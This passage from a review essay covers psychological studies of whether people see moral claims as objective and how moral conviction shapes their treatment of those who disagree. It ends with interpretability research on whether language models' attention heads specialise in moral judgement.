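| Racial discrimination | 54 | 79 |
| Giving anonymously to charity | 36 | 51 |
| Assisted death | 10 | 17 |
| Abortion | 8 | 22 |
| Stem cell research | 6 | 24 |
| Sinatra and Bolton | 3 | 17 |

These students treated the permissibility of abortion almost the same way as the merits of Frank Sinatra. Strength of agreement explains some of this, since they agreed more strongly with the statement about robbery than with the one about abortion. But it cannot explain all of it, because only 12% called one statement of taste true, though students agreed with it nearly as strongly as with the one about robbery.

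Few people took the same view of every ethical statement. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment, and 9 of the 76 people in the second, put all eight statements they rated on the same side of the line. Scores were higher among people who based their ethics on a divine being, or who thought that every good person shares their ethical beliefs. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which two characters, John and Fred, disagree about whether an act is bad. Participants who were more open to new experiences more often said that neither man had to be wrong.

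In *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?*, Goodwin and Darley (2012) found that people regard claims that an act is bad as more objective than claims that an act is good, which fits the difference between robbery and charity. They also found that people regard a moral belief as more objective if they think others share it. People are therefore least likely to think there is a correct answer to the most divisive moral questions.

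Other researchers have found much the same ranking. In *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), participants attributed almost as much objectivity to ethical statements as to physical facts, and much less to tastes. *Moral objectivism in cross cultural perspective* reports very similar patterns among Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants. In all three groups, how inclined people were to see an ethical statement as a matter of fact varied with how strongly they felt about it, how far their society agreed about it and how old they were.

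Answers also depend on who is disagreeing. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues) reports six studies in which people gave objectivist answers about members of their own culture, but increasingly relativist ones as the culture or way of life of the person judging became more foreign. *Folk moral objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) disputes this for harmful acts. When the researchers changed the design, for instance by varying whether the alien could understand the harmful action, most participants gave objectivist answers. People who decline to call an alien mistaken may therefore mean only that the alien does not know what harm is.

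Moss and colleagues (2025) summarise the research as showing that people think about morality pluralistically, judging some moral issues to be objective and others relative, and that people differ in which issues they judge to be objective.

### What young children say

Turiel's interviews suggested that small children regard hitting as wrong whatever the teacher says. Heiphetz and Young (2016), in *Can only one person be right?*, asked whether children also think that moral disputes have one right answer. They showed 84 four- to six-year-olds pictures of pairs of children who disagreed, and asked whether only one child in each pair could be right or both could. Forty-nine adults answered the same questions online.

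Some of the disputes were about facts, some about opinions, and some about widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether it is better to share with someone or to pull their hair. In the controversial moral disputes, the children on the screen disagreed about two similar acts, such as whether it is worse to stomp on someone's foot or to hit them, or whether it is better to help with a project or to bake someone cookies.

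The young children said that only one person could be right as often for the widely shared moral beliefs as for facts. Adults said this less often for those beliefs than for facts, and about half the time overall. Both age groups said it less often for the controversial moral disputes. When the dispute was over two kind acts, every adult said that both people could be right.

Someone who thinks stomping and hitting are equally bad has good reason to say neither child is wrong, even if she thinks morality is as objective as arithmetic. A third study largely meets this objection, because its questions were not near-ties and it found the same pattern. The widely shared belief was about mocking a poor classmate, and the controversial one was about telling small lies to be kind.

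Heiphetz and Young suggest that people become less objectivist as they meet reasonable people who disagree with them. This cannot be the only influence, because in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* younger participants saw ethical statements as less objective than older participants did.

Children may even doubt that other people are *able* to hold different moral beliefs. Confer, Schleihauf and Engelmann tested children aged five to eight and adults in two studies. Participants of all ages thought that people could not give up a moral belief for a different one, just as they could not give up a belief supported by evidence, and young children thought this more strongly than adults. *Children Deny That God Could Change Morality* extends Turiel's question about the teacher's permission to God. That study asked 129 American children about propositions such as that it is not okay to call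 someone a mean name.

### Like a fact or like a preference

Goodwin and Darley made people classify each statement as true, false or an opinion. Theriault and Young (2018) point out that this can make morals, facts and preferences look more distinct than they are, because people cannot answer that a claim is a bit of each.

In *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*, Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) showed 68 American adults 72 claims, divided equally among facts, morals and preferences, without saying which was which. Participants rated each claim on three separate scales for how much it was about facts, about morals and about preferences, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

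| Claims | About facts | About morals | About preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5.46 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Morals | 2.11 | 4.82 | 4.21 |
| Preferences | 1.57 | 1.21 | 5.68 |

Participants rated moral claims as being about preferences nearly as much as about morals, and hardly about facts. The researchers had left out controversial issues such as abortion, so disagreement over those cannot explain the result. They found the same result with claims adapted from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Among these, people rated only claims about harm as clearly more about morals than about preferences, which gives some support to Gray's view that harm is the typical moral subject.

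Theriault and colleagues then scanned the brains of 25 people while they read the same claims and said how much they agreed. The researchers looked mainly at regions that are active when people think about what others believe, want or intend. They located these regions in each person by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about misleading photographs.

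Two regions at the front of the brain, in the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active for morals and preferences than for facts. No brain region was more active for both morals and facts than for preferences. In three of the five regions the researchers had located, the detailed pattern of activity for morals was also easier to tell apart from the pattern for facts than from the pattern for preferences. But in three regions further back, moral claims produced more activity than either facts or preferences.

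To find out why morals and preferences overlap, Theriault and colleagues had other people rate how much each claim made them think about somebody's mental states. After they adjusted for these ratings, the difference between moral claims and facts was no longer statistically significant in either front region. They concluded that thoughts about mental states explain the overlap almost entirely, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. In the region where the overlap was greatest, the estimated difference fell only from 0.222 to 0.119, and the mental-state ratings no longer reliably predicted activity either.

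The overlap does not show that people think moral claims lack correct answers. If someone said that slavery was acceptable, most of us would think hard about the speaker and also think that the speaker was mistaken. Theriault and colleagues suggest that moral claims stand out because they are so informative about the person who makes them.

This also helps to explain why Theriault and colleagues' ratings differ so much from Goodwin and Darley's scores. Goodwin and Darley chose statements on which students had strong views and then told them that somebody disagreed. Theriault and colleagues did not mention any disagreement, and they note that people may describe their moral beliefs as more factual when they have to defend them. A person can consistently think that morality is about what people care about and that someone who approves of robbery is wrong.

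The brain-imaging study *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* compared moral choices with perceptual ones. People made both kinds of choice about identical stimuli, so only the question changed, as in Van Bavel's experiments. The same mathematical model of decision-making fitted both kinds, but difficult moral choices and difficult perceptual choices produced different patterns of brain activity. One region responded in opposite directions to the two kinds of difficulty.

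*Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* compares choices about saving or harming people with choices about money. Again, similar models fitted both kinds of choice, but the brain areas involved differed. The choices differed in subject as well as in the standard of judgement, so the difference in brain areas might come from thinking about people instead of money.

A brain area can respond differently to moral and financial choices without being reserved for morality. Greene and Young (2020) conclude that none of the neural systems known to shape moral thinking "appears to be specifically moral", which agrees with Greene and Haidt's review from 18 years earlier.

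### What the questions leave out

Suppose an American student believes that right and wrong are whatever her society says they are. She will call another American who approves of bank robbery mistaken, so Goodwin and Darley will classify her as an objectivist. But philosophers usually take objective moral truth to mean that an act such as robbery would be wrong whatever anyone thought, and she does not believe this.

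This is one of ten problems that Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, find in the usual questions. When people say that the other person is mistaken, they may simply be condemning the act again. They may call something an opinion because they are unsure about it or know that society is divided. Researchers have also decided which statements are moral, although participants might not agree.

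Pölzler and Wright tried to do better by teaching participants some philosophy first. They explained the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants had understood it. The survey took 45 minutes on average. They excluded 55 of the 172 participants, for instance because they had rushed or had copied their explanations from Wikipedia.

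In one task, participants read about two people from the same culture who disagreed about whether something was bad. Participants who said only one of them was right then read about two people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with the majority in their own culture. Those who now said both were right counted as believing that culture determines morality. Those who still said only one was right read a third story, in which God had given the two people different commands. This story was meant to identify participants who think morality depends on God.

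Few participants believed in objective moral truths, a view Pölzler and Wright call realism. Realist answers made up 23% of responses to the general questions and 12% of responses to disagreements about ten particular moral sentences. When participants had to say what morality is most like, 46% chose social conventions, 28% personal taste, 11% religion and 10% science or mathematics.

In Pölzler and Wright's study, only 2% of answers about racial discrimination in hiring were realist, although 79% of Goodwin and Darley's participants had said that a statement about racial discrimination could have a correct answer. Both figures could be accurate, because many people apparently think that moral claims can be true but that their truth depends on culture or the individual. Of the answers about hiring discrimination in Pölzler and Wright's study, 41% made the truth depend on culture and 35% made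 it depend on the individual. About three quarters of their participants' answers also treated moral sentences as capable of being true or false.

Pölzler and Wright's own questions favour the opposite, anti-realist answer. Most offered four anti-realist options and two realist ones. In the disagreement task, participants counted as realists only if they said at least twice that only one person was right, while any other first answer made them anti-realists. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge the imbalance but say they could not avoid it without leaving out views that people hold. In a separate study, they also found that the same task classified most answers about science as realist and most answers about conventions and preferences as anti-realist. This is a good reply, since the science questions had the same number of options.

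It is harder to know whether people held these views before the survey began. Only 35% of the students classified all the example sentences correctly on their first attempt, even after reading the explanation. Some may have had no settled opinion about the nature of morality and formed one during the tasks. Pölzler and Wright list this possibility among their ten problems and do not claim to have ruled it out.

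"Objective" may also cover several beliefs that researchers should measure separately. *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measure* distinguishes between seeing moral truth as independent, as universal and as divine. In a book on the subject, Wright asks separately whether people take a claim to be moral, capable of being true, objectively true and true for everyone.

### From what people believe to what is so

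Some philosophers have used ordinary opinion as evidence that morality is objective. David McNaughton, whom Pölzler and Wright quote, argues that we should presume that things are as we experience them, and that we experience moral value as independent of our beliefs and feelings. If most people do not experience it that way, the argument fails. Pölzler and Wright suggest that the presumption may then favour anti-realism.

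The first of these conclusions is stronger than the second. An argument can fail without its conclusion being false, and the opinions of 117 people who have just had a short introduction to philosophy are weak evidence about whether moral facts exist. Even if everyone thought robbery was objectively wrong, that would not show that it is, because they might all have learned this from strict parents, as Foot suspected. *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (2019) adds that the experiments do not directly address the traditional philosophical questions, because psychologists' methods and distinctions do not quite match those of philosophers. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Reality and the Empirical Sciences*, Pölzler himself considers the earlier studies inconclusive even about what people believe.

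Psychologists can study perceived objectivity without knowing whether people are right about it. A man who thinks his neighbour is mistaken about abortion will behave accordingly, whether or not the question has a correct answer.

### What this means for Haidt, Turiel and Skitka

The finding that moral judgements are faster supports Haidt's account only slightly. The students took more than three seconds to judge each action, far longer than the quarter of a second in which Haidt says evaluation begins, and they were only slightly slower to judge usefulness and pleasantness. They could also switch standards when the experimenter asked them to, and an account in which actions automatically set off feelings gives us no reason to expect that. Haidt could answer that the first flash of feeling came and went before anyone pressed a key, and these experiments could not have detected it.

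His comparison with taste also has limits. It may describe how people reach their moral verdicts, and ratings collected by Theriault and colleagues suggest that people see some likeness between morals and preferences. But people respond differently to moral disagreement than to disagreement about taste. Most of Goodwin and Darley's participants thought that a person who approved of robbing banks was mistaken, while few thought this of someone who preferred Michael Bolton.

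Van Bavel and colleagues kept the subject the same and still found differences, so what an action is about cannot be all that matters. This is a problem for those who define morality by its subject, such as Turiel. Subject matter does not determine perceived objectivity either, since robbery, abortion and assisted death all concern rights or welfare, but people see a correct answer far more often for robbery. Turiel can fairly reply that he studied a different question, whether children think rules depend on authority. Kumar's proposal is more vulnerable because he includes objectivity among the features that usually mark a moral wrong. If Pölzler and Wright are right, most people do not believe in objectivity in the philosophers' sense, so Kumar would have to mean something weaker, such as that a person who disagrees is mistaken by the standards of one's own society.

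Skitka's view fits Van Bavel's results best, because she holds that the same issue can be moral for one person and not for another. The third experiment suggests that even one person can judge the same action in moral terms and then in non-moral terms within a few minutes. Skitka measures whether a person's attitude rests on right and wrong when no experimenter has told them how to judge, which is more lasting than a shift of this kind.

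Abortion is an awkward case for her because it is her standard example of an issue on which many people have moral convictions, yet 92% of Goodwin and Darley's students called the statement about it an opinion. Perhaps those students had little moral conviction about abortion, or perhaps people can hold a strong moral conviction while admitting that it is an opinion. Goodwin and Darley measured how strongly the students agreed with each statement but not whether their views were moral convictions, so their data don't show which explanation is right.

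## How people treat those who disagree with them morally

One guest may leave her steak untouched because she hates the flavour, and another because she thinks it is wrong to raise cattle for meat. Luttrell and Togans (2021) use a very similar example to introduce research on what such a difference leads to. The more people see their attitude as based on morality, the more distance they keep from those who disagree, the less willing they are to compromise, and the more animosity they show. In Stevenson's terms, people seem especially unwilling to let moral differences rest. However, most of these findings are correlations, and the comparison with taste is less simple than it looks.

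### Roommates, study partners and dates

In *Differentiating diversities*, Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom (2001) asked students at the University of Virginia how much diversity they wanted among the people around them. American universities were praising diversity in general, but the researchers suspected that different kinds had quite different effects. They distinguished demographic diversity, such as differences of race, religion and social class, from moral diversity, which exists when many members of a group do not share its most valued ideas of right and wrong.

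Their first study covered 32 of the 35 members of a male fraternity, and their second covered 39 psychology students who belonged to no fraternity or sorority. The students rated how much diversity they would like in the whole university, in a seminar of ten people and in a roommate, on a scale from 0 (everyone the same as me) to 9 (most people unlike me). The researchers asked about demographic features, political views, tastes, sex, alcohol and drugs. The table gives some of the averages from the second study.

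| Kind of difference | University | Seminar | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 6.79 | 7.05 | 4.41 |
| Religion | 6.59 | 7.08 | 4.87 |
| Taste in music | 6.97 | 7.11 | 2.31 |
| Views on abortion | 5.33 | 5.44 | 3.69 |
| Views on gun control | 4.51 | 5.51 | 3.64 |
| Views on alcohol use | 4.13 | 4.82 | 2.28 |

In every setting, students wanted less variety in moral and political views than in ethnicity or religion. The fraternity members gave similar answers. Both groups wanted the most diversity in a seminar, although the researchers had expected students to like it best at a distance.

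The paper's subtitle is "Moral diversity is not like other kinds", but its results on music do not fit that claim well. Students were glad to share a university with people whose musical taste differed from their own, but they wanted a roommate to agree with them about music even more than about abortion. The gap was wider in the fraternity, at 2.34 for music and 4.66 for abortion. This makes sense, since a roommate's music can keep a student awake and a roommate's opinions do not. Haidt and his co-authors set out to compare moral differences with demographic ones, and their result on that comparison is clear, but people do not always mind a moral difference more than a difference of taste.

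The fraternity members also rated how 43 descriptions of an applicant would affect his chances. Scores ran from −1, if everyone would be less likely to admit him, to +1, if everyone would be more likely. Politics hardly mattered on average. A strong conservative scored 0.06 and a strong liberal −0.09, while a man who loved athletics scored 0.75. But individual members preferred applicants who shared their own politics. The correlations between a member's own position and his response to an applicant ran from 0.49 to 0.62 for gun control, affirmative action and party politics, but were close to zero for social class. The correlation for playing loud rap music was 0.53, so here too a taste could matter as much as a principle.

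In the third study, 248 students read about a stranger in a questionnaire that avoided the word "diversity". Some imagined the stranger as a partner for coursework and others as a blind date. They rated how much each of 15 facts about the stranger would attract them or put them off. On average, differences of race, religion and class did not affect the choice of a study partner, but students were reluctant to work with somebody who disagreed with them about abortion, gay rights or politics, even though the two would only share the reading.

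Nearly every difference made students less willing to date someone, except wealth, which made them more willing. Of the white students, 58% said that learning a 
potential date was Black would make them more reluctant. Haidt and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that students were not just giving respectable answers. It also shows that race still mattered a good deal in intimate contact. When the researchers excluded social class, the gap between moral and demographic differences was smaller for dates than for study partners.

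Haidt and colleagues give a practical and a conceptual explanation for the students' preferences. On the practical side, people like those who share their attitudes, and Haidt and colleagues share Durkheim's worry about communities without common rules. On the conceptual side, someone who regards tolerance as a moral good thinks everybody ought to be tolerant. If she says she would rather live in a world where many people are not, she seems to be treating tolerance as a personal taste, like a fondness for jazz.

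The conceptual explanation is hasty, because a person can believe that everybody ought to share her view of abortion and still want opponents in her seminar, since she might be wrong or might learn to argue better. The students wanted more variety of moral opinion in seminars than anywhere else. The practical explanation fits this better, since people need to agree less in a seminar than in a shared bedroom.

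These encounters were imagined, and imagined choices can be a poor guide to real ones. An earlier experiment that Haidt and colleagues cite offers some reassurance because it involved real choices. In 1966 Milton Rokeach and Louis Mezei had Black and white participants discuss an issue with several people who were secretly working for the researchers, then pick companions for a coffee break. Participants more often chose people of another race who shared their beliefs than people of their own race who did not. Another limitation is that Haidt and colleagues decided which issues were moral, so their studies cannot show whether students who had no moral feelings about gun control minded disagreement about it less.

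### The chair with the book bag

Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis (2005) let participants decide whether an issue was moral. They measured each participant's moral conviction about the issue and controlled statistically for attitude strength. They ran two surveys, measured how far apart people sat in a third study, and observed groups in a fourth.

*Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* (Bauman and Helzer, 2023) describes surveys in which participants said how comfortable they would be with a person who disagreed with them on an issue. Participants named the issues themselves or researchers supplied them, such as capital punishment, marijuana and nuclear power. People with stronger moral convictions were less comfortable with opponents as friends, romantic partners, shopkeepers and doctors. The result for shopkeepers is more telling than the result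 for friends, because people can buy from a shopkeeper without sharing his moral views.

In the third study, the researchers told each student that she would meet another student as part of research on how people get to know each other. They also told her, supposedly in confidence, that the other student was strongly pro-choice. When she entered the room, she saw a chair with a jacket and a book bag on it and a stack of chairs against the far wall. The experimenter pretended to be surprised that the other student was missing, asked the participant to take a chair from the stack, and went to look. When he came back, he measured the distance between her chair and the one with the jacket and bag.

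All the students expected a pro-choice partner. Pro-life students with stronger moral convictions about abortion put their chairs further away, while pro-choice students with stronger convictions put theirs closer. Conviction therefore led students to keep away from an opponent and sit closer to an ally, rather than making them unfriendly in general.

The absent student was always pro-choice, so the only students avoiding an opponent were pro-life, and some other feature of pro-life students might have explained why they sat further away. Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues (2008) largely removed this worry by finding similar effects when the absent student was pro-life and when the disagreement was about other issues that people often regard as moral.

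The chair study also helps explain why Boris Bizumic and colleagues reported in 2017 that moral conviction was unrelated to prejudice. In their later review, Skitka and colleagues point out that this research did not take into account whether participants were on the same side as the people they were judging. If stronger conviction makes people keep closer to those who agree with them and further from those who disagree, the two effects can cancel out in an average.

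The fourth study had groups discuss a divisive issue and look for a procedure to settle it. Some groups contained only people who agreed about the issue, and others were mixed. In mixed groups, stronger moral conviction was associated with less goodwill and cooperation, and with more trouble finding a procedure. When people cannot resolve a disagreement, they usually live with it by agreeing on a procedure, such as a vote, but moral conviction seems to make even that harder.

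Researchers have since found that people in China as well as the United States prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree with them morally. Children and adolescents are also less accepting of disagreement when they consider the issue a moral one.

### Courts, majorities and a stolen pen

If people judge a procedure by whether it gives the right answer, they should judge courts the same way. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. Skitka's group had asked people about the issue and about the Court before the ruling. The strength of people's moral convictions was a better predictor of whether they thought the ruling fair and accepted it than their earlier opinion of the Court was. Opponents with strong convictions thought the decision unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong convictions thought it fair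 and binding. A later study of the Court's decision on same-sex marriage gave the same result.

People with a moral conviction can also stop caring how an outcome comes about. Skitka and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned that a criminal defendant had been either killed by a vigilante before his trial or executed after a fair one. Participants who were sure he was guilty, and so had a moral conviction that he must be punished, thought his death equally fair either way. Those who were sure he was innocent thought it equally unfair either way. Only those who could not tell whether he was guilty cared whether he had received a trial.

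Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler (2008) had people read about a legal decision that agreed with their moral convictions, went against them or had nothing to do with them. The researchers then handed out a questionnaire with a pen and asked for both back at the end. Participants were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their convictions than if it had agreed with them. Because the pen had no connection with the case, this suggests that the decision had weakened their respect for rules in general.

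People also tend to keep their moral convictions when others disagree. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) exposed participants to group pressure to reconsider their views on torture. Luttrell (2016) reports in *Making It Moral* that the more participants saw their view as a moral matter, the less they changed it. This held after the researchers controlled for attitude strength. Other experiments have found that people with moral convictions stand by their positions in public too. According to *Moral and religious convictions*, independence from authorities and peers is the most reliably replicated effect in research on moral conviction.

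This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' experiment with the Reddit dilemmas, in which people often became less sure of a moral judgement when they learned that most of the forum disagreed. But the participants had only just read about a stranger's quarrel, so they had no settled view of it. Someone with no moral convictions about wealth can still judge that a man should have told his partner he was a millionaire. People are probably open to influence when they judge a new case and much less so on issues where they already have a moral conviction. If so, Haidt's social persuasion link has more effect in gossip than in political disagreements.

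People who see a political issue in moral terms think worse of proposed compromises on it and give less support to candidates willing to negotiate. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2020) tested this with bargaining games adapted to represent compromises on political issues. Participants who held their position as a moral conviction bargained more aggressively when they believed the other player disagreed with them, and were less likely to compromise.

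### Interests, values and offers of money

In ordinary bargaining, each side gives up something it wants for something it wants more. Stevenson's union and company might settle on a wage halfway between their demands. Marina Kouzakova, Naomi Ellemers, Fieke Harinck and Daan Scheepers (2012) tested whether people respond differently when a dispute is about values. They kept the issue the same and changed only how they described it.

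In the first study, people considered a range of conflicts that the researchers presented as clashes of either values or interests. In the second, the researchers led participants to think about either their values or their interests when taking a position, then introduced someone who took the opposite one. In both studies, people who thought of the conflict as one of values felt more personally involved and saw less common ground with the other side. The researchers suggest that this is why disputes over values escalate more easily. However, values include more than morality, and the researchers measured how people saw the dispute, not whether they settled it.

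A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other material gain. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) described peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required a concession on something many participants held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some participants read about the concession alone, others about the same deal with an added material benefit, and others about a deal in which the enemy also gave up something it held sacred.

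Among people who held the issue sacred, adding money to these deals increased support for violent opposition to them, the opposite of what we would expect if people were weighing material gains. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced that support, although it brought no material gain. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) found a similar reaction in Iran, where a fairly small part of the population regarded nuclear energy as a sacred value. Offers of economic rewards and threats of economic punishment made these people angrier and more disapproving.

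These experiments are stronger evidence than a survey in one respect, because the researchers chose which deal each participant read about, though not who held the land sacred. Suspicion may also explain part of the reaction, since a settler who hears that a foreign government will pay for his land could take the payment as a sign that the deal is bad. But suspicion alone cannot easily explain why an enemy's symbolic concession helped, while the idea that money insults a sacred value explains both results.

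### Whether morality is the cause

The students in the chair study already held their convictions about abortion, so those with strong ones may have differed from the others in many other ways, for instance by having more activist friends. Skitka and her colleagues controlled for attitude strength, but if a few questions about importance and certainty miss part of how much a person cares, that part may show up as an effect of moral conviction.

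There is some evidence against the idea that the effects of moral conviction are just left over from attitude strength. Photographs of aborted foetuses raised moral conviction but not ratings of importance. Skitka and colleagues add that measures of attitude strength and moral conviction are sometimes related to other responses in opposite directions. If the effects of moral conviction were left over from attitude strength, they should have been in the same direction.

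People may dislike their opponents because they see an issue as moral, and may also come to see it as moral because they dislike their opponents. In the survey of the 2012 presidential campaign, people's moral convictions grew with their hostility to a candidate, and conviction early in the campaign also predicted more hostility later on.

The best way to separate these possibilities is to change whether people see an attitude as moral without changing the attitude itself. Luttrell and colleagues did this in three experiments. In the first, 138 students read about an invented plan to make final-year students pass a set of exams before graduating, and wrote down their thoughts. Some then reflected on how these thoughts related either to their moral beliefs or to the value of equality. Others were told that a computer analysis had found that their thoughts reflected either moral concerns or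 the value of tradition, but the researchers had chosen these results in advance.

Students in the moral groups were no more or less in favour of the exams than the rest, but their opinions better predicted whether they would sign a petition for the plan or vote for it. In the second experiment, the researchers used a similar fake analysis to tell 73 students who supported recycling that their reasons were either moral or practical. The students then read an essay against recycling, and those who believed their reasons were moral changed their minds less. Since the essay might have appealed mainly to practical people, the researchers ran a third experiment with 100 adults and an essay that also made moral arguments, and got the same result.

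In a reply printed with Luttrell's article, the jury consultant Sonia Chopra doubts whether the comparison groups were really non-moral, because many people value equality or tradition on moral grounds. This is a fair point about the first experiment. If she is right, both groups in that experiment had moral reasons and differed only in whether anyone had called those reasons moral. That would fit Luttrell's conclusion that merely thinking of an attitude as moral makes it firmer.

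The experiments were small, and none included an opponent. They show that seeing an attitude as moral can make people act on it and resist arguments against it, but not that it makes them sit farther from someone who disagrees. Kouzakova and colleagues came closer to testing how people treat opponents, since their participants faced one. However, those participants were thinking about values in general.

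In another experiment, described by Bauman and Helzer, Menegatti and colleagues (2020) led participants to see someone they were about to meet as moral or immoral, sociable or unsociable, or competent or incompetent. Participants copied their partner's movements less and sat in a more closed posture when they thought the partner was immoral than when they thought the partner was unsociable or incompetent. Observers also found the conversations with supposedly immoral partners less smooth. So a moral fault harms a conversation more than other faults do, at least when researchers choose the faults.

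Bauman and Helzer think that people readily infer that someone who disagrees with them morally is immoral. When somebody breaks a rule that everyone supposedly knows, others explain it by that person's character rather than the circumstances. Someone who thinks that abortion is obviously wrong will find it hard to see a neighbour's contrary view as an honest mistake. Consistent with this, Wright and Pölzler found in *Should morality be abolished?* that intolerance went with treating a moral issue as objective, apparently because people felt more conviction about such issues and believed that more people agreed with them. If so, moral disagreement need not make people intolerant when they do not think that the issue has an objective answer.

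### Factual disputes that turn moral

A dispute about facts can also make people cold toward those who disagree with them. Whether masks slow the spread of a virus is a scientific question, but during the COVID-19 pandemic many people came to see wearing one as a moral duty, or forcing others to wear one as a moral wrong. Bauman and Helzer cite mask-wearing as an issue that divided people once it became moral.

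People can also regard careless thinking as a moral fault. *Moralized Rationality* measured how far participants thought it morally wrong to form beliefs without logic and evidence. It also measured how much social distance they wanted from a particular person, before and after learning that the person was rational or irrational. After learning this, participants who scored high on moralised rationality wanted an average of 1.03 points more distance from the irrational person and 0.28 points less from the rational one. Those who scored low wanted 0.66 points more distance from the irrational person and hardly any less from the rational one.

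The guest who mentioned cholesterol may therefore lose a friend, if the friend thinks that repeating a health claim without checking it is irresponsible. The dispute began with a question a laboratory could answer, but the friend is now judging the guest's character. Researchers who sorted disputes by subject would count this one as factual and wrongly conclude that people can be as cold towards each other over factual disagreements as over moral ones.

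In the same figures, people who did not regard irrationality as much of a moral matter still kept well away from the irrational person, and taking account of moral attitudes to rationality explained only about 2% more of the variation in responses. Moral conviction can explain only part of this avoidance, because people have many reasons for avoiding someone who reasons badly and only some of them are moral.

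### Where intuition comes in

Nearly all of this evidence concerns moral conviction, which does not have to come from intuition. Haidt and colleagues describe the moral goods in their diversity studies as intuitions, but their questionnaires recorded only considered preferences. Stronger moral convictions are associated with greater bodily arousal, measured through the skin. This shows that people have feelings about these issues, but not that the feelings came before the reasons.

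The most direct evidence on intuition comes from Baumgartner and Morgan (2019), who found that the link between moral conviction and intolerance was stronger when participants had another mental task to do, which leaves less attention for careful thought, and weaker when they were in a mindful state. Skitka and colleagues take this to mean that convinced people react to opponents more or less automatically. The finding supports Haidt's picture of quick, unplanned reactions, but it concerns reactions to opponents, not to the issue itself. A woman might become a vegetarian after years of reasoning and still recoil automatically from a butcher.

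Luttrell's experiments show that some effects of moral conviction do not depend on intuition. Students who read in a fake computer report that their opinion about recycling was based on moral reasons held on to it more firmly. The report could not have changed where the opinion came from, so the effect came from what the students believed about their opinion.

Haidt's social persuasion link works mainly between friends, which helps explain why moral disagreements last so long. Someone who avoids working with opponents, sits far from them and would rather not buy bread from them has few friends among them. Skitka and colleagues explain the experiments on group pressure similarly, arguing that people with strong moral convictions have little wish to learn the right answer from those who disagree with them.

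## Whether language models separate moral judgements from other evaluations

Psychologists have to infer how people reach a moral verdict from answers, reaction times and brain scans. Researchers who study language models can also copy, remove or change parts of a model while it runs and see how this affects the verdict. They can therefore investigate whether moral judgement in a model is something separate or one use of a general ability to tell good from bad, a question on which Turiel and Haidt disagree in the case of people.

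Language models' answers suggest that they draw some distinction between moral judgements and other evaluations. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Models from four of the companies rated mere breaches of social norms, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, close to 0 on average. Yet on average the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than Americans did. These ratings do not show how a model arrives at them, since a model that evaluated everything in the same way could also rate breaches of social norms close to 0 if it judged them harmless.

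### Copying, removing and adding

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one. Inside each layer, units called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 512 attention heads in total.

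Researchers use activation patching to find the attention heads that affect a model's verdict. They write two prompts that differ in a word or two, such as one about comforting a crying child and one about mocking the child. They then run the model on the mocking prompt, but replace one head's output with its output from the comforting prompt. If the verdict becomes more favourable, that head carries some of the difference between the two prompts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of such methods, treats activation patching as the main causal technique, but notes that some researchers question how reliably it locates the source of a behaviour.

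Researchers can also remove a head, usually by replacing its output with its average, and see how much the verdict weakens. Or they can add a direction to the hidden state. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes finding this direction by taking the hidden states for one sort of text and subtracting those for a contrasting sort. Adding it pushes the model's answers towards the first sort.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

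A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgement of somebody's conduct and contains the word "morally". A head that changes the answer might be responding to any of these features. Liga and colleagues designed their phrase pairs to distinguish between these possibilities. They used 187 pairs that their annotators had confirmed as matters of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and another 40 in which nobody's conduct is judged.

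| Standard | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting (or mocking) a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting (or forgetting) the tent before the first camping trip |
| Manners | 22 | Greeting (or avoiding) the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming (or hacking) the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying (or trusting) a surprising statistic before citing it |
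| None | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain (or severe drought) |

The researchers gave these phrases to 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The 14 consisted of seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each tested before and after training to follow instructions. They had 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Every phrase ended in either "is morally" or just "is". To measure a model's verdict, the researchers added up the probabilities it gave to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong".

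In each model they had already picked out ten heads that looked moral in a search with other phrases. They now measured the effect of every head on each new pair, and worked out what share of the total effect came from those ten. Then they calculated

ratio = (average share on moral pairs) ÷ (average share on pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence)

If the heads specialised in morality, the ratio would be well above 1. Across the 14 models, it was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The heads that seemed specific to morality contributed just as much when the models evaluated hedges and tents.

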